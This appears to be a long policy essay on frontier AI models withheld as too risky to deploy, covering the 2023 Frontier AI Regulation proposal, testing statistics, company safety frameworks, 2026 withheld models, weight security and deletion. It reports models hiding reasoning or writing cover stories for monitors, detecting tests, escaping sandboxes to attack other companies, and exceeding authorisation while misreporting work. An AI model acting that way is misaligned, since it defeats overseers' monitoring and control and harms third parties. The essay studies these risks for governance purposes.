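# Research on AI models judged too risky to deploy: expert consultation and regulatory approval

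## The 2023 proposal and what it asks for

A held-back model is an AI model that its developer has trained but decided not to deploy because it judged the risks too high. Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company, either the public or a few selected customers. Withholding a model leaves open what the developer does with it internally. The model is still on the developer's computers, and staff usually have reasons to keep running it, whether to measure how dangerous it is, test safeguards on it, train it further, or use it for their work.

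*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is a long white paper published in July 2023 by twenty-four authors from universities, think tanks, AI companies and a law firm. One paragraph recommends that the developer of a model judged too risky to deploy should guard it against theft and consider deleting it. Anyone who continues to experiment with the model should do so cautiously, in consultation with outside experts, and perhaps only with a regulator's permission. The paper covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level that exists, which could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks. Severe risks are those of large-scale harm to public safety or global security, through people's misuse of the model or through the model's own actions.

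### How a model can do harm before its release

A language model begins as a huge set of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. In training, a program has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from a very large collection. After each round of predictions, the program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next round. This can take several months for a frontier model, and developers commonly save a copy partway through to check progress. Developers then make further adjustments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups under the name post-training. Some refine the model for particular tasks, and others teach it to refuse harmful requests.

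Developers test the model during and after training. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers check whether it can do something that could cause severe harm, such as guiding a non-expert through making a biological weapon. Employees often start using the model well before any release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

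So by the time anybody decides about release, a working model has existed for a while, and somebody may already have stolen it. The economics make theft attractive. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues noted, the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, while running a finished one cost vastly less. Whoever copies the weights has the model without that expense, and without the developer's safeguards. Meta's LLaMA model gave an early example: in February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. (That was a leak from a limited release and not a break-in, but Meta lost control of the weights all the same.)

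Internal use, meaning the developer's own use of a model for real work, carries other risks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies often run versions with fewer restrictions than customers would face, including "helpful-only" versions built to comply with any request. These systems may also be allowed to read private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. A dishonest employee therefore has a stronger tool than any customer does. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, expects companies to use future systems internally for long periods before release, potentially for as long as those systems are in service.

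Delaney and colleagues say developers should also worry about covert actions by the model itself, such as attempts to copy its own weights out of the company or to sabotage the training of its successors. Testing for these tendencies also gives the model a chance to act on them, because testers have to let it act to see what it does. Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that recent internal models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they did, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

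### Four classes of risk

The 2023 paragraph is part of a scheme for making release decisions. Assessors first ask which dangerous capabilities a model has or could have, and how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model makes the risk of harm significantly higher than it would be without the model. Assessors use the answers to put the model in one of four classes, each with its own rule. Anderljung and colleagues offer the scheme as an example and concede that a real one would need more nuance.

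| Result of the assessment | Example system | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk, even assuming substantial later enhancements | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions about biology and some high-school ones | No extra restrictions from frontier AI regulation |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | A personal assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a human, but cannot generate novel insights | Limits on passing the weights to high-risk parties; careful monitoring, for perhaps 12 months, after which the model could move to the lowest class |
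| Some severe risks, but also some safe uses | An assistant that can help generate new vaccines but, without significant safeguards, can also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity | Deployment with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users, limits on further training by customers, bans on certain applications, and stringent monitoring |
| Severe risks that nobody can mitigate with enough confidence | An assistant that can design novel pathogens capable of a COVID-level pandemic and order their manufacture on its own | No deployment; protection against theft; possible deletion; restricted experiments |

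All four examples come from biology, but the scheme does not require the risk to be biological. In 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its cyberattack capability.

The two upper classes differ partly in the quality of the safeguards. A model that could help somebody design a pathogen belongs in the third class if the developer can reliably block that use, and in the fourth if nobody trusts the block enough. The same weights could therefore change class because safeguards improved or because somebody found a way around them.

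The authors say that a model can leave the second class through the monitoring period. They describe no way for a model to leave the fourth, beyond a general remark that developers and regulators will need methods for updating a classification as information comes in. Two of them went a little further in a follow-up article, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024), which describes the strictest option as not deploying a model "until risks are sufficiently reduced". Reducing those risks presumably involves some experiments on the model, so the clause about further experiments matters.

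### The rule for the highest class

The rule against deployment is unclear about a developer's internal use of a model. Anderljung and colleagues mostly have broad deployment in mind, through chatbots, open release of the weights, or an interface that lets other companies' software use the model. If a developer keeps a fourth-class model as a coding assistant for its own engineers, that could count as a small deployment, which the rule forbids, or as further experimentation, which it permits with caution. The ambiguity persists in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which treats a deployment decision as a decision about releasing a system, while observing that the most advanced systems often go into internal deployment first.

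The developer should also secure the model from theft "by malicious actors". The authors set no standard of security here, though they call for state-of-the-art measures in a list of additional practices. The thieves they describe elsewhere range from lone cybercriminals to states. Delaney and colleagues, writing three years later about internal models, focus instead on threats from employees and from the model itself.

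The proposal says only that the developer "should consider" deletion. It gives no test for when the developer should delete the weights, and it does not ask a developer that keeps them to justify the choice.

The proposal does not define the next phrase, "any further experimentation". The word "any" suggests that it covers whatever somebody does with the model after judging it too risky, including testing, study, further training and internal use. It would then apply both to a researcher who tests the model for signs of deception and to one who trains it to be more capable. This breadth makes some sense, because the authors stress elsewhere that fine-tuning (further training on a specialised set of data) and access to new tools can make a model more capable. An experiment can therefore change the capabilities that the developer is trying to control. But the broad reading also covers many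 harmless runs, and the authors set no threshold below which a run is too minor to count.

The proposal comes closest to explaining "significant caution" in its list of desirable features for evaluations, one of which is that testers can perform them safely, in sandboxed or simulated environments where necessary. A sandbox is a closed-off computer system from which a program should not be able to reach the outside world. The proposal does not specify who judges whether the sandbox is good enough.

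The consultation clause calls for "independent safety experts", but again the detail has to come from another part of the paper. For outside scrutiny before deployment, the paper recommends auditors and testers who have experience with the most advanced models, enough access to them, and adequate time and resources. It also recommends that the results reach the public or an appropriate regulator. These conditions could also apply to experiments on a held-back model, but they don't specify who chooses the experts, who pays them, or what happens when they object. As worded, the clause would let a developer hear the experts out, disagree, and go ahead, because it calls for consultation and not consent.

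Approval by a public authority would close that gap, but the authors recommend it less firmly than the measures before it in the paragraph. They use "should" for those measures, but write only that experiments "could be subject to regulatory approval". In a footnote on supervisory bodies, they call the question of which new or existing agency would be suitable very important, but do not answer it. Anderljung and Korinek went further six months later and proposed a new federal body in the United States, possibly inside the Department of Commerce. For the riskiest systems, they suggested that the company submit a safety case, which is a structured written argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. However, their main concern was still whether a model should be released to users. Nobody had worked out how an authority would approve a particular experiment on a model that stays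 inside the company.

This vagueness could be defended using later work by some of the same people. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that policymakers begin mostly with high-level principles, because safety practices are immature and detailed rules would soon go out of date. "Significant caution" could count as such a principle. But the recommendation is conditional on regulators and third parties closely overseeing how developers comply, and the 2023 paragraph makes the regulator's involvement optional.

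### Why the authors reached back into development

Anderljung and colleagues thought regulation of frontier models should begin earlier than most product regulation, which begins when a product reaches the market. They argue that licensing only deployment may be inadequate because people can steal or leak a model beforehand. The line between development and deployment is also blurred in practice, since developers often deploy a model on a small scale, have crowdworkers test it and use it internally before any wide release. Some models may never be meant for wide release, since a company might keep a model to produce inventions and sell only the inventions.

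The 2023 proposal suggests that a licence might cover development as well as deployment. The licence could require adequate security, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. The proposal cites experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens as precedents, since American authorities already intervene at the research stage in both cases.

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, starts from the same worry but reaches a different conclusion. A developer may find out only after training that a model is dangerous, or may build a dangerous one on purpose to study it. In either case, somebody might steal the model or deploy it by accident. The article concludes that states should decide which systems are too risky to develop in the first place. If that worked, there would be fewer models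 judged too risky to deploy. But this depends on predicting a model's capabilities before training, and Anderljung and colleagues found no rigorous method for doing so. A rule for models that already exist still seems necessary.

### What the authors were unsure about

Several of the doubts the authors list concern the proposal's foundations. They disagreed about how to define frontier AI. Some preferred a definition based on whether a developer is pushing the limits of capability, because then nobody has to judge a model's dangers before knowing whether the rules apply. They did not know how soon dangerous capabilities would arrive. The proposal also assumes that training such models will continue to require large resources. If millions of people could train them, safeguarding a few companies' models would achieve much less.

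The authors' other doubts apply directly to the experiments clause. They warned that regulation might burden research on reliability and safety, and so worsen the problem it was meant to solve. For example, slow permission to work on a held-back model would also delay people trying to make it safe. The authors also feared that regulators would lack expertise and come to depend on the companies they oversee, and that governments might abuse the power to decide who may develop what.

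The title page also states that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim, so the paragraph is not a consensus of all twenty-four authors. Some of them worked for companies building frontier models. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager name Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft in a summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, and call the suspicion of bias "healthy". They also leave open whether a licensing regime was warranted or feasible at the time.

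In 2023 the fourth class appeared to be empty, because no broadly capable model was yet known to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. By November 2026, Mills was reporting that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether anyone could safely release their companies' strongest models. Mills, who cited more than two dozen unnamed sources, also reported that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve their strongest future models for internal use.

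## How a model comes to be judged too risky

The 2023 proposal applies only after someone has concluded that a model poses severe risks that cannot be reduced with enough confidence. No single test is enough to reach that conclusion. Before anyone decides whether to release the model, its developer has to work out how it could do harm, find out whether it is capable of doing so, try out the safeguards, and estimate how much risk remains.

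### From threat scenario to decision

Assessing a model's risk starts with a threat scenario, which describes who could do what harm with the model, and how. For example, a criminal with modest skills might ask a model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, write code that exploits it, and break in. Developers turn scenarios like this into thresholds. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes these as measurable points at which specific dangerous scenarios become possible. OpenAI calls its highest threshold Critical. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either independently find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

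Testers then run dangerous-capability evaluations, in which they give the model tasks from the scenario, such as breaking into a practice network, and see how far it gets. Success proves that the model has the capability, but failure may only mean that the testers didn't draw it out. In the public record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques for drawing out capabilities, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models as a result.

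If the model can do its part in the scenario, the developer tests whether safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's plans from 2024 describe four layers against misuse. The company checks who its customers are and what they want the model for. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, screen requests and answers in real time. Slower monitoring programs review finished conversations. Staff repair the safeguards when somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of getting past them. Testers take the role of a criminal and look for jailbreaks.

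Harm from the model's own actions calls for other safeguards, mainly training, monitoring and sandboxes. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems to test the containment.

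The developer then estimates the remaining risk, which depends on how often people would attempt the harm, how often they would get past the safeguards, how much the model would help them, and how bad the result would be. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, staff judge how likely severe harm is given the safeguards. OpenAI may release a highly capable model only when the risks are "sufficiently minimized". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, finds it very unclear what level of assurance against misuse would be enough. The 2023 proposal has the same gap, since its standard is "sufficiently high confidence", with no number.

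Finally, someone has to decide whether to deploy the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff who review the safeguards and can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation has to agree to them.

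### Why confidence is hard to get

"Cannot be mitigated with high confidence" is a claim about the evidence as well as the model. Two equally dangerous models could be judged differently because testers had studied one for longer. A developer could also make a model acceptable to release without changing it, by collecting better evidence that the safeguards work. Limited testing should therefore count against release, but whether it does depends on who has the burden of proof.

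In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. This preliminary finding was enough for OpenAI to pause any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, Help Net Security reported.

In February 2026, Anthropic had a similar doubt about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It determined that the model had not, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' work or the company's.

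It takes many tests to be confident that a safeguard rarely fails. Suppose testers attack a safeguard *n* times and never get through. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

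After 300 runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to establish that. A 1% rate would be far too high for a safeguard against mass harm, since 100,000 dangerous requests would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million runs without a failure. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

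Real tests give weaker evidence than this, because the trials are rarely independent. Suppose the 300 attempts are ten ideas, each tried in thirty wordings, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The testers then effectively have ten trials, and the bound is about 26%. Attackers also search for weak points rather than picking methods at random, and once one finds a jailbreak, others can copy it. A low average failure rate in testing may be of little use for predicting what happens after that.

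The calculation fails if the model recognises the test, because three million clean runs would then show only how it behaves when it detects a test. Researchers used to catch bad intentions partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that, according to sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". OpenAI now evaluates how reliably its monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment.

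Developers can reduce the number of tests they need by using several safeguards. If three layers each fail at most 1% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, all three should fail together no more than about once in a million attempts. Testing each layer 300 times takes 900 runs instead of 3 million. But the layers' failures are probably related. A request in an obscure code might get past both the classifier that screens it and the program that reviews the conversation later. To claim high confidence, a developer therefore has to explain why the layers would not fail together, and test that explanation. This kind of reasoning belongs in a safety case. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had begun to require safety cases.

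### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary framework that sets thresholds and describes what the company will do when a model reaches them.

| Framework | Top thresholds | Who decides | Development past a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | Critical: the model could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | May continue if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks during development |
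| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 of May 2026 | Include AI that doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and help with producing novel chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic; its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of risk reports | Anthropic is free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework, as Newman and colleagues describe its use in 2025 | Critical capability levels, with an alert threshold below them | Google | After an alert, Google sped up its safeguards and prepared a response plan |

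Google's alert threshold addresses the risk, present in the other columns, that a developer may find out too late. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in spring 2025. Google wrote that revisions over the next few months might reach the critical level, so it evidently meant to keep developing the model while it prepared. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but called it "chilling" that Google alone set the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it, and chose the response.

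OpenAI and Anthropic both began with firmer rules about continued development. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework barred further development of any model that still scored "critical" after safeguards. The 2025 version allows work on a critical model to continue if the safeguards are good enough, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The two rules might give the same result in practice, since safeguards could also lower a model's score under the old one, but the old rule was clearer about what OpenAI had to do if the safeguards fell short. OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

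Anthropic changed its policy more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company "deploy or store" a model beyond the existing threshold only with the required safeguards in place. Including storage brought the policy unusually close to the concerns of the 2023 proposal, because it meant that even keeping a dangerous model needed a justification.

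Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and reports that quantify the risks of its deployed models, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. Outsiders could have held Anthropic to its 2023 promise, but the clarification does not commit the company to pausing.

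None of these thresholds quite matches the 2023 category. A company bases its threshold on what a model can do, then asks whether safeguards make the risk acceptable. Anderljung and his co-authors reserved their strictest rule for models that remain too dangerous even with safeguards. A model can therefore reach the top of OpenAI's scale and still be fit for release under both schemes.

### Which models of 2026 fit the definition

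Several models made news in 2026 because their developers restricted or withheld them, but most of these cases only partly fit the 2023 definition.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first such model to get wide attention. Anthropic kept it from general release but still deployed it to selected partners. The third class of the 2023 scheme allows this limited deployment for models that also have safe uses, such as finding software flaws so that their owners can fix them. The restriction was also temporary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on X that the company held Mythos back from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

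Astra followed a similar course. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence of Critical capability as preliminary. OpenAI confirmed the rating at the start of September and began releasing the model, now named GPT-6 Astra, within days. It restricted the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group.

In November OpenAI went further and released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the first users were a small group of vetted customers, and that OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to everyone it had approved for advanced security work. The company's researchers had used the model to help develop working attacks on 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel,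 the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of them were previously unknown. OpenAI evidently believed that vetting its customers reduced the risk enough. The two models belong in the 2023 category only if that belief was wrong, in which case OpenAI should not have released them even to a few customers.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better candidate, because OpenAI decided in September not to release it at all. This time the reason was the model's behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and how it reported its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on a trade-off. OpenAI wants a model to keep going when a task gets difficult, which GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models, but a persistent model may also push past the limits its user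 has set.

Jain did not say that this created a severe risk. One could argue that it did, but only by inference from other models. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and a model with similar skills that exceeds its instructions might do serious damage. The attack on Hugging Face showed roughly how that could happen. OpenAI explained in November that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, which suggests that it expects to fix the problem.

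Anthropic's pause on general releases comes closest to the 2023 wording about safeguards. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed some launches because its protections against misuse were not yet strong enough. He came close to saying that Anthropic could not mitigate the risk with enough confidence. But the pause covers only *general* release, so selected partners might still receive the models, as they did with Mythos Preview. Scripps News also reports that Anthropic will wait six weeks before it begins training its next model. Amodei called this delay a proactive step and not a response to a particular danger, so it is not evidence that any existing model is too risky.

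If Mills's sources are right, the unreleased models that worried them would be the best example of models judged too risky to deploy. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the companies' public ones. Some insiders thought the problem of controlling them could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

Some evidence supports this account. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, so the company had at least one very capable model that it hadn't released. Six days after the report, Amodei confirmed in an announcement that Anthropic was postponing launches. Neither company denied the central claim in its reply to Mills. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI's pointed to new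 safety requirements that could slow its releases.

But that support doesn't establish that the models are too dangerous to release, because the sources are unnamed and an employee's fear is not the result of an assessment. Mills names no model that went through the steps above and failed. As of November 2026, GPT-6.1 Astra was the clearest named example of a model kept entirely from the public on safety grounds, but OpenAI had not publicly declared its risk severe.

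### Incentives to hide danger and to advertise it

A developer that finds a severe risk may lose sales and fall behind its rivals. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned prospective investors in the papers for its stock market listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Employees of the leading companies told Mills they feared that executives would put profits first.

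Managers can influence a risk judgment without falsifying results, by giving testers less time or stopping tests before the answer becomes awkward. They also control what the public reads. Amodei conceded this about Anthropic's own risk reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that long reports may be incomplete. Independent audits might help, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. Thezvi also gives the companies some credit, because their published reports often contain findings that embarrass them.

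A company can also move the threshold. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 safeguards by the time a model needed the level below, ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had not fully done this when Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need ASL-3, in May 2025. The definition lacked a set of tests that would give early warning. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that it did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

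Such changes may be innocent, since people wrote the early thresholds before they had seen a model that came near them, and some were bound to need correcting. But when a company revises a rule just as it begins to apply, an outsider can't easily tell a correction from a concession. Newman and colleagues propose that governments, academics and civil society help set the thresholds, with a margin of safety for uncertainty. They compare this to food and medicines, where manufacturers don't have the final say on what is safe. A company could then no longer change a threshold on its own, though it could still test its models poorly.

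Other critics suspect the companies of exaggerating. Calling a model dangerous also makes it sound impressive, and warnings may help an established company by encouraging rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to meet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. Tech Trenches makes the case in detail, noting that Amodei announced the delays eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that the price rose about 7% that morning. Nobody outside the company had seen the original training schedule, so nobody could verify that it had slipped. Anthropic had also released updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

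The blog post also gives reasons not to take this argument too far. It accepts that the training delay was probably real, because Anthropic had mentioned it in the listing papers, where a false statement carries legal risk. An index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the price rise is weak evidence of how investors took the news. And if Amodei's account of the lost lead is accurate, holding Mythos back for four months was a damaging way to get publicity.

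The same company can exaggerate some risks and conceal others. It might gain by warning about AI in general, or about models it hasn't released, while looking less closely at the product it wants to sell soon. Outside checks are the best way to find out whether a company is doing either. For example, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, classed 81 of the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber helped find as high severity and began releasing fixes. This supports OpenAI's claim that the model is capable, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's vetting will keep the model away from criminals. For most of the models in Mills's report, the public has no comparable evidence of what they can do.

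## Keeping the model secure or deleting it

The 2023 proposal lets the developer of a held-back model choose between guarding it and deleting it. The developer has to decide before planning any experiments, because deleting the model ends the research and every month of research prolongs the risk of theft.

### What thieves could take, and who they are

The finished weights are the obvious target for theft. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Developers can slow theft over a network by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days, which gives security staff some time to notice.

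Other versions of the model need the same protection. A copy saved late in training may be almost as capable as the finished model, and one from before the safety training has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Staff may also have made helpful-only versions for testing. A criminal would probably prefer any of these to the version the developer prepared for customers.

Somebody with enough computing power could build a similar model using the training data and code, or using knowledge of the developer's methods, which is harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by the American research organisation RAND, identifies 44 ways of stealing such knowledge and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

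A model's answers are also valuable because somebody can collect a large number of them and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Outsiders can't put questions to a held-back model, but they could use its saved conversations with staff for distillation if those conversations leaked.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers protect their whole development environment against threats from inside and outside the company. Insiders are hard to stop because some need access to the model's weights for their jobs. Outsiders may also try to enter the premises or plant listening devices. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that Anthropic planned to have its offices swept for hidden surveillance equipment.

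The model could also escape on its own. According to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release played the main part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The models involved also compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. However, Standart does not report that the models copied terabytes of weights to an outside computer and ran them there, which is harder than breaking into other systems.

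A model that nobody is running can't act, so storage mainly carries the risk of theft by people. The risk from the model's own actions returns when someone switches it on. Even security specialists make mistakes when running a model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists an incident in August in which Meta's Muse model hacked another company. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had let the model reach the internet during tests by Irregular, a security firm.

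### RAND's five security levels

A claim that a model is secure means little unless it specifies which thieves the developer expects to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND in 2024, provided a common way to measure this. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer to get its weights in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo and colleagues estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

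| Security level | Attackers that the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets and make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

A model in the highest class of the 2023 scheme would arguably need SL5, because a state might spend a great deal to get a system that can design pandemic pathogens or break into well-defended networks. But the industry is still working out what SL5 requires. The first revision of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), describes SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" a state's efforts to get such a model, so even the highest level does not guarantee protection. It also calls for rules that let AI developers keep working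 productively, since the strictest security would make a data centre almost unusable.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and lists the security of model weights among their common elements. However, a company's promise to protect its weights is much weaker evidence that they are secure than an inspection would be.

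Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the standard as partly a means of protecting weights from theft. Anthropic's policy required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by hacktivists and organised cybercrime groups. That is close to SL3 but doesn't match it exactly, because Anthropic had just excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard. Anthropic itself decided that it met the requirement.

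By November 2026 Anthropic wanted stronger protection. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports Amodei's explanation that the company had delayed its next training run "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on tightly restricted computing clusters, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* adds that the company plans to move more of its research into similar environments and is replacing outside software with its own, which would remove some routes into its systems. These accounts establish that security improved, but they don't place the clusters on RAND's scale or show which attackers the new security would stop.

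Mathur reports that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said this was representative of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. It is unclear from the count how many of the flaws were serious, or whether any gave access to the weights. Still, a company with that many unknown flaws could easily have overestimated its security. A developer that stores a dangerous model for years also has to expect attackers to get better tools for finding any remaining flaws.

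### What deletion can achieve

To delete a model, a developer has to find every copy. Training software saves copies automatically, backup systems duplicate them, and a large model runs on many machines at once. Ordinary deletion may also leave the data on a drive until something overwrites it. If the developer has encrypted all the stored copies, it can instead destroy every copy of the key, which makes the files useless even if some are never found. This doesn't help if a thief copied the weights while they were decrypted to run the model.

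Proving to an outsider that a model was deleted is harder. An inspector can watch staff wipe the drives, compare the drives with an inventory, and look through access records for signs of copying. These checks can show that the listed copies are gone, but not that the list was complete. A company that wanted to keep a secret copy would leave it off the list. The inspector's confidence therefore depends on records that the company started keeping when it began training the model, before it had a reason to hide anything.

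Deletion also leaves the developer able to make a similar model. With the same data and code, a second training run would produce different weights but probably much the same abilities. It would mostly take computing time, and the time needed tends to fall as chips and methods improve. The developer could destroy the data and code as well, but it probably needs them for its other models. RAND found that the know-how is also in documents, communications and people's expertise. If the developer has already trained a newer model on the deleted model's answers, the newer model may retain some of the deleted model's abilities.

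Deleting a model mainly protects against thieves. They could use a stored model immediately, but if they stole only the code and data, they would still have to pay for training. Deletion restrains the developer much less, because the developer can retrain the model. Retraining does cost money and involve many people, though, so it is harder to do on impulse than loading a stored file.

A developer that stores the model can encrypt a single copy, keep it off any network and away from the machines staff use every day, and divide the key among several people so that none of them can unlock it alone. If one of these people worked for an outside organisation, the company couldn't secretly start using the model again. These measures would protect against theft and the temptation to use the model almost as well as deletion does, and still allow later research.

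### Reasons to keep a dangerous model

The strongest reason to keep a dangerous model is to learn how the danger arose. If a model deceives its users, researchers may want to compare it with earlier versions, examine its internal workings, and test whether a change in training removes the behaviour. They can't do much of this with a written description, and a less capable model may not behave the same way, so the dangerous model may be the only suitable subject.

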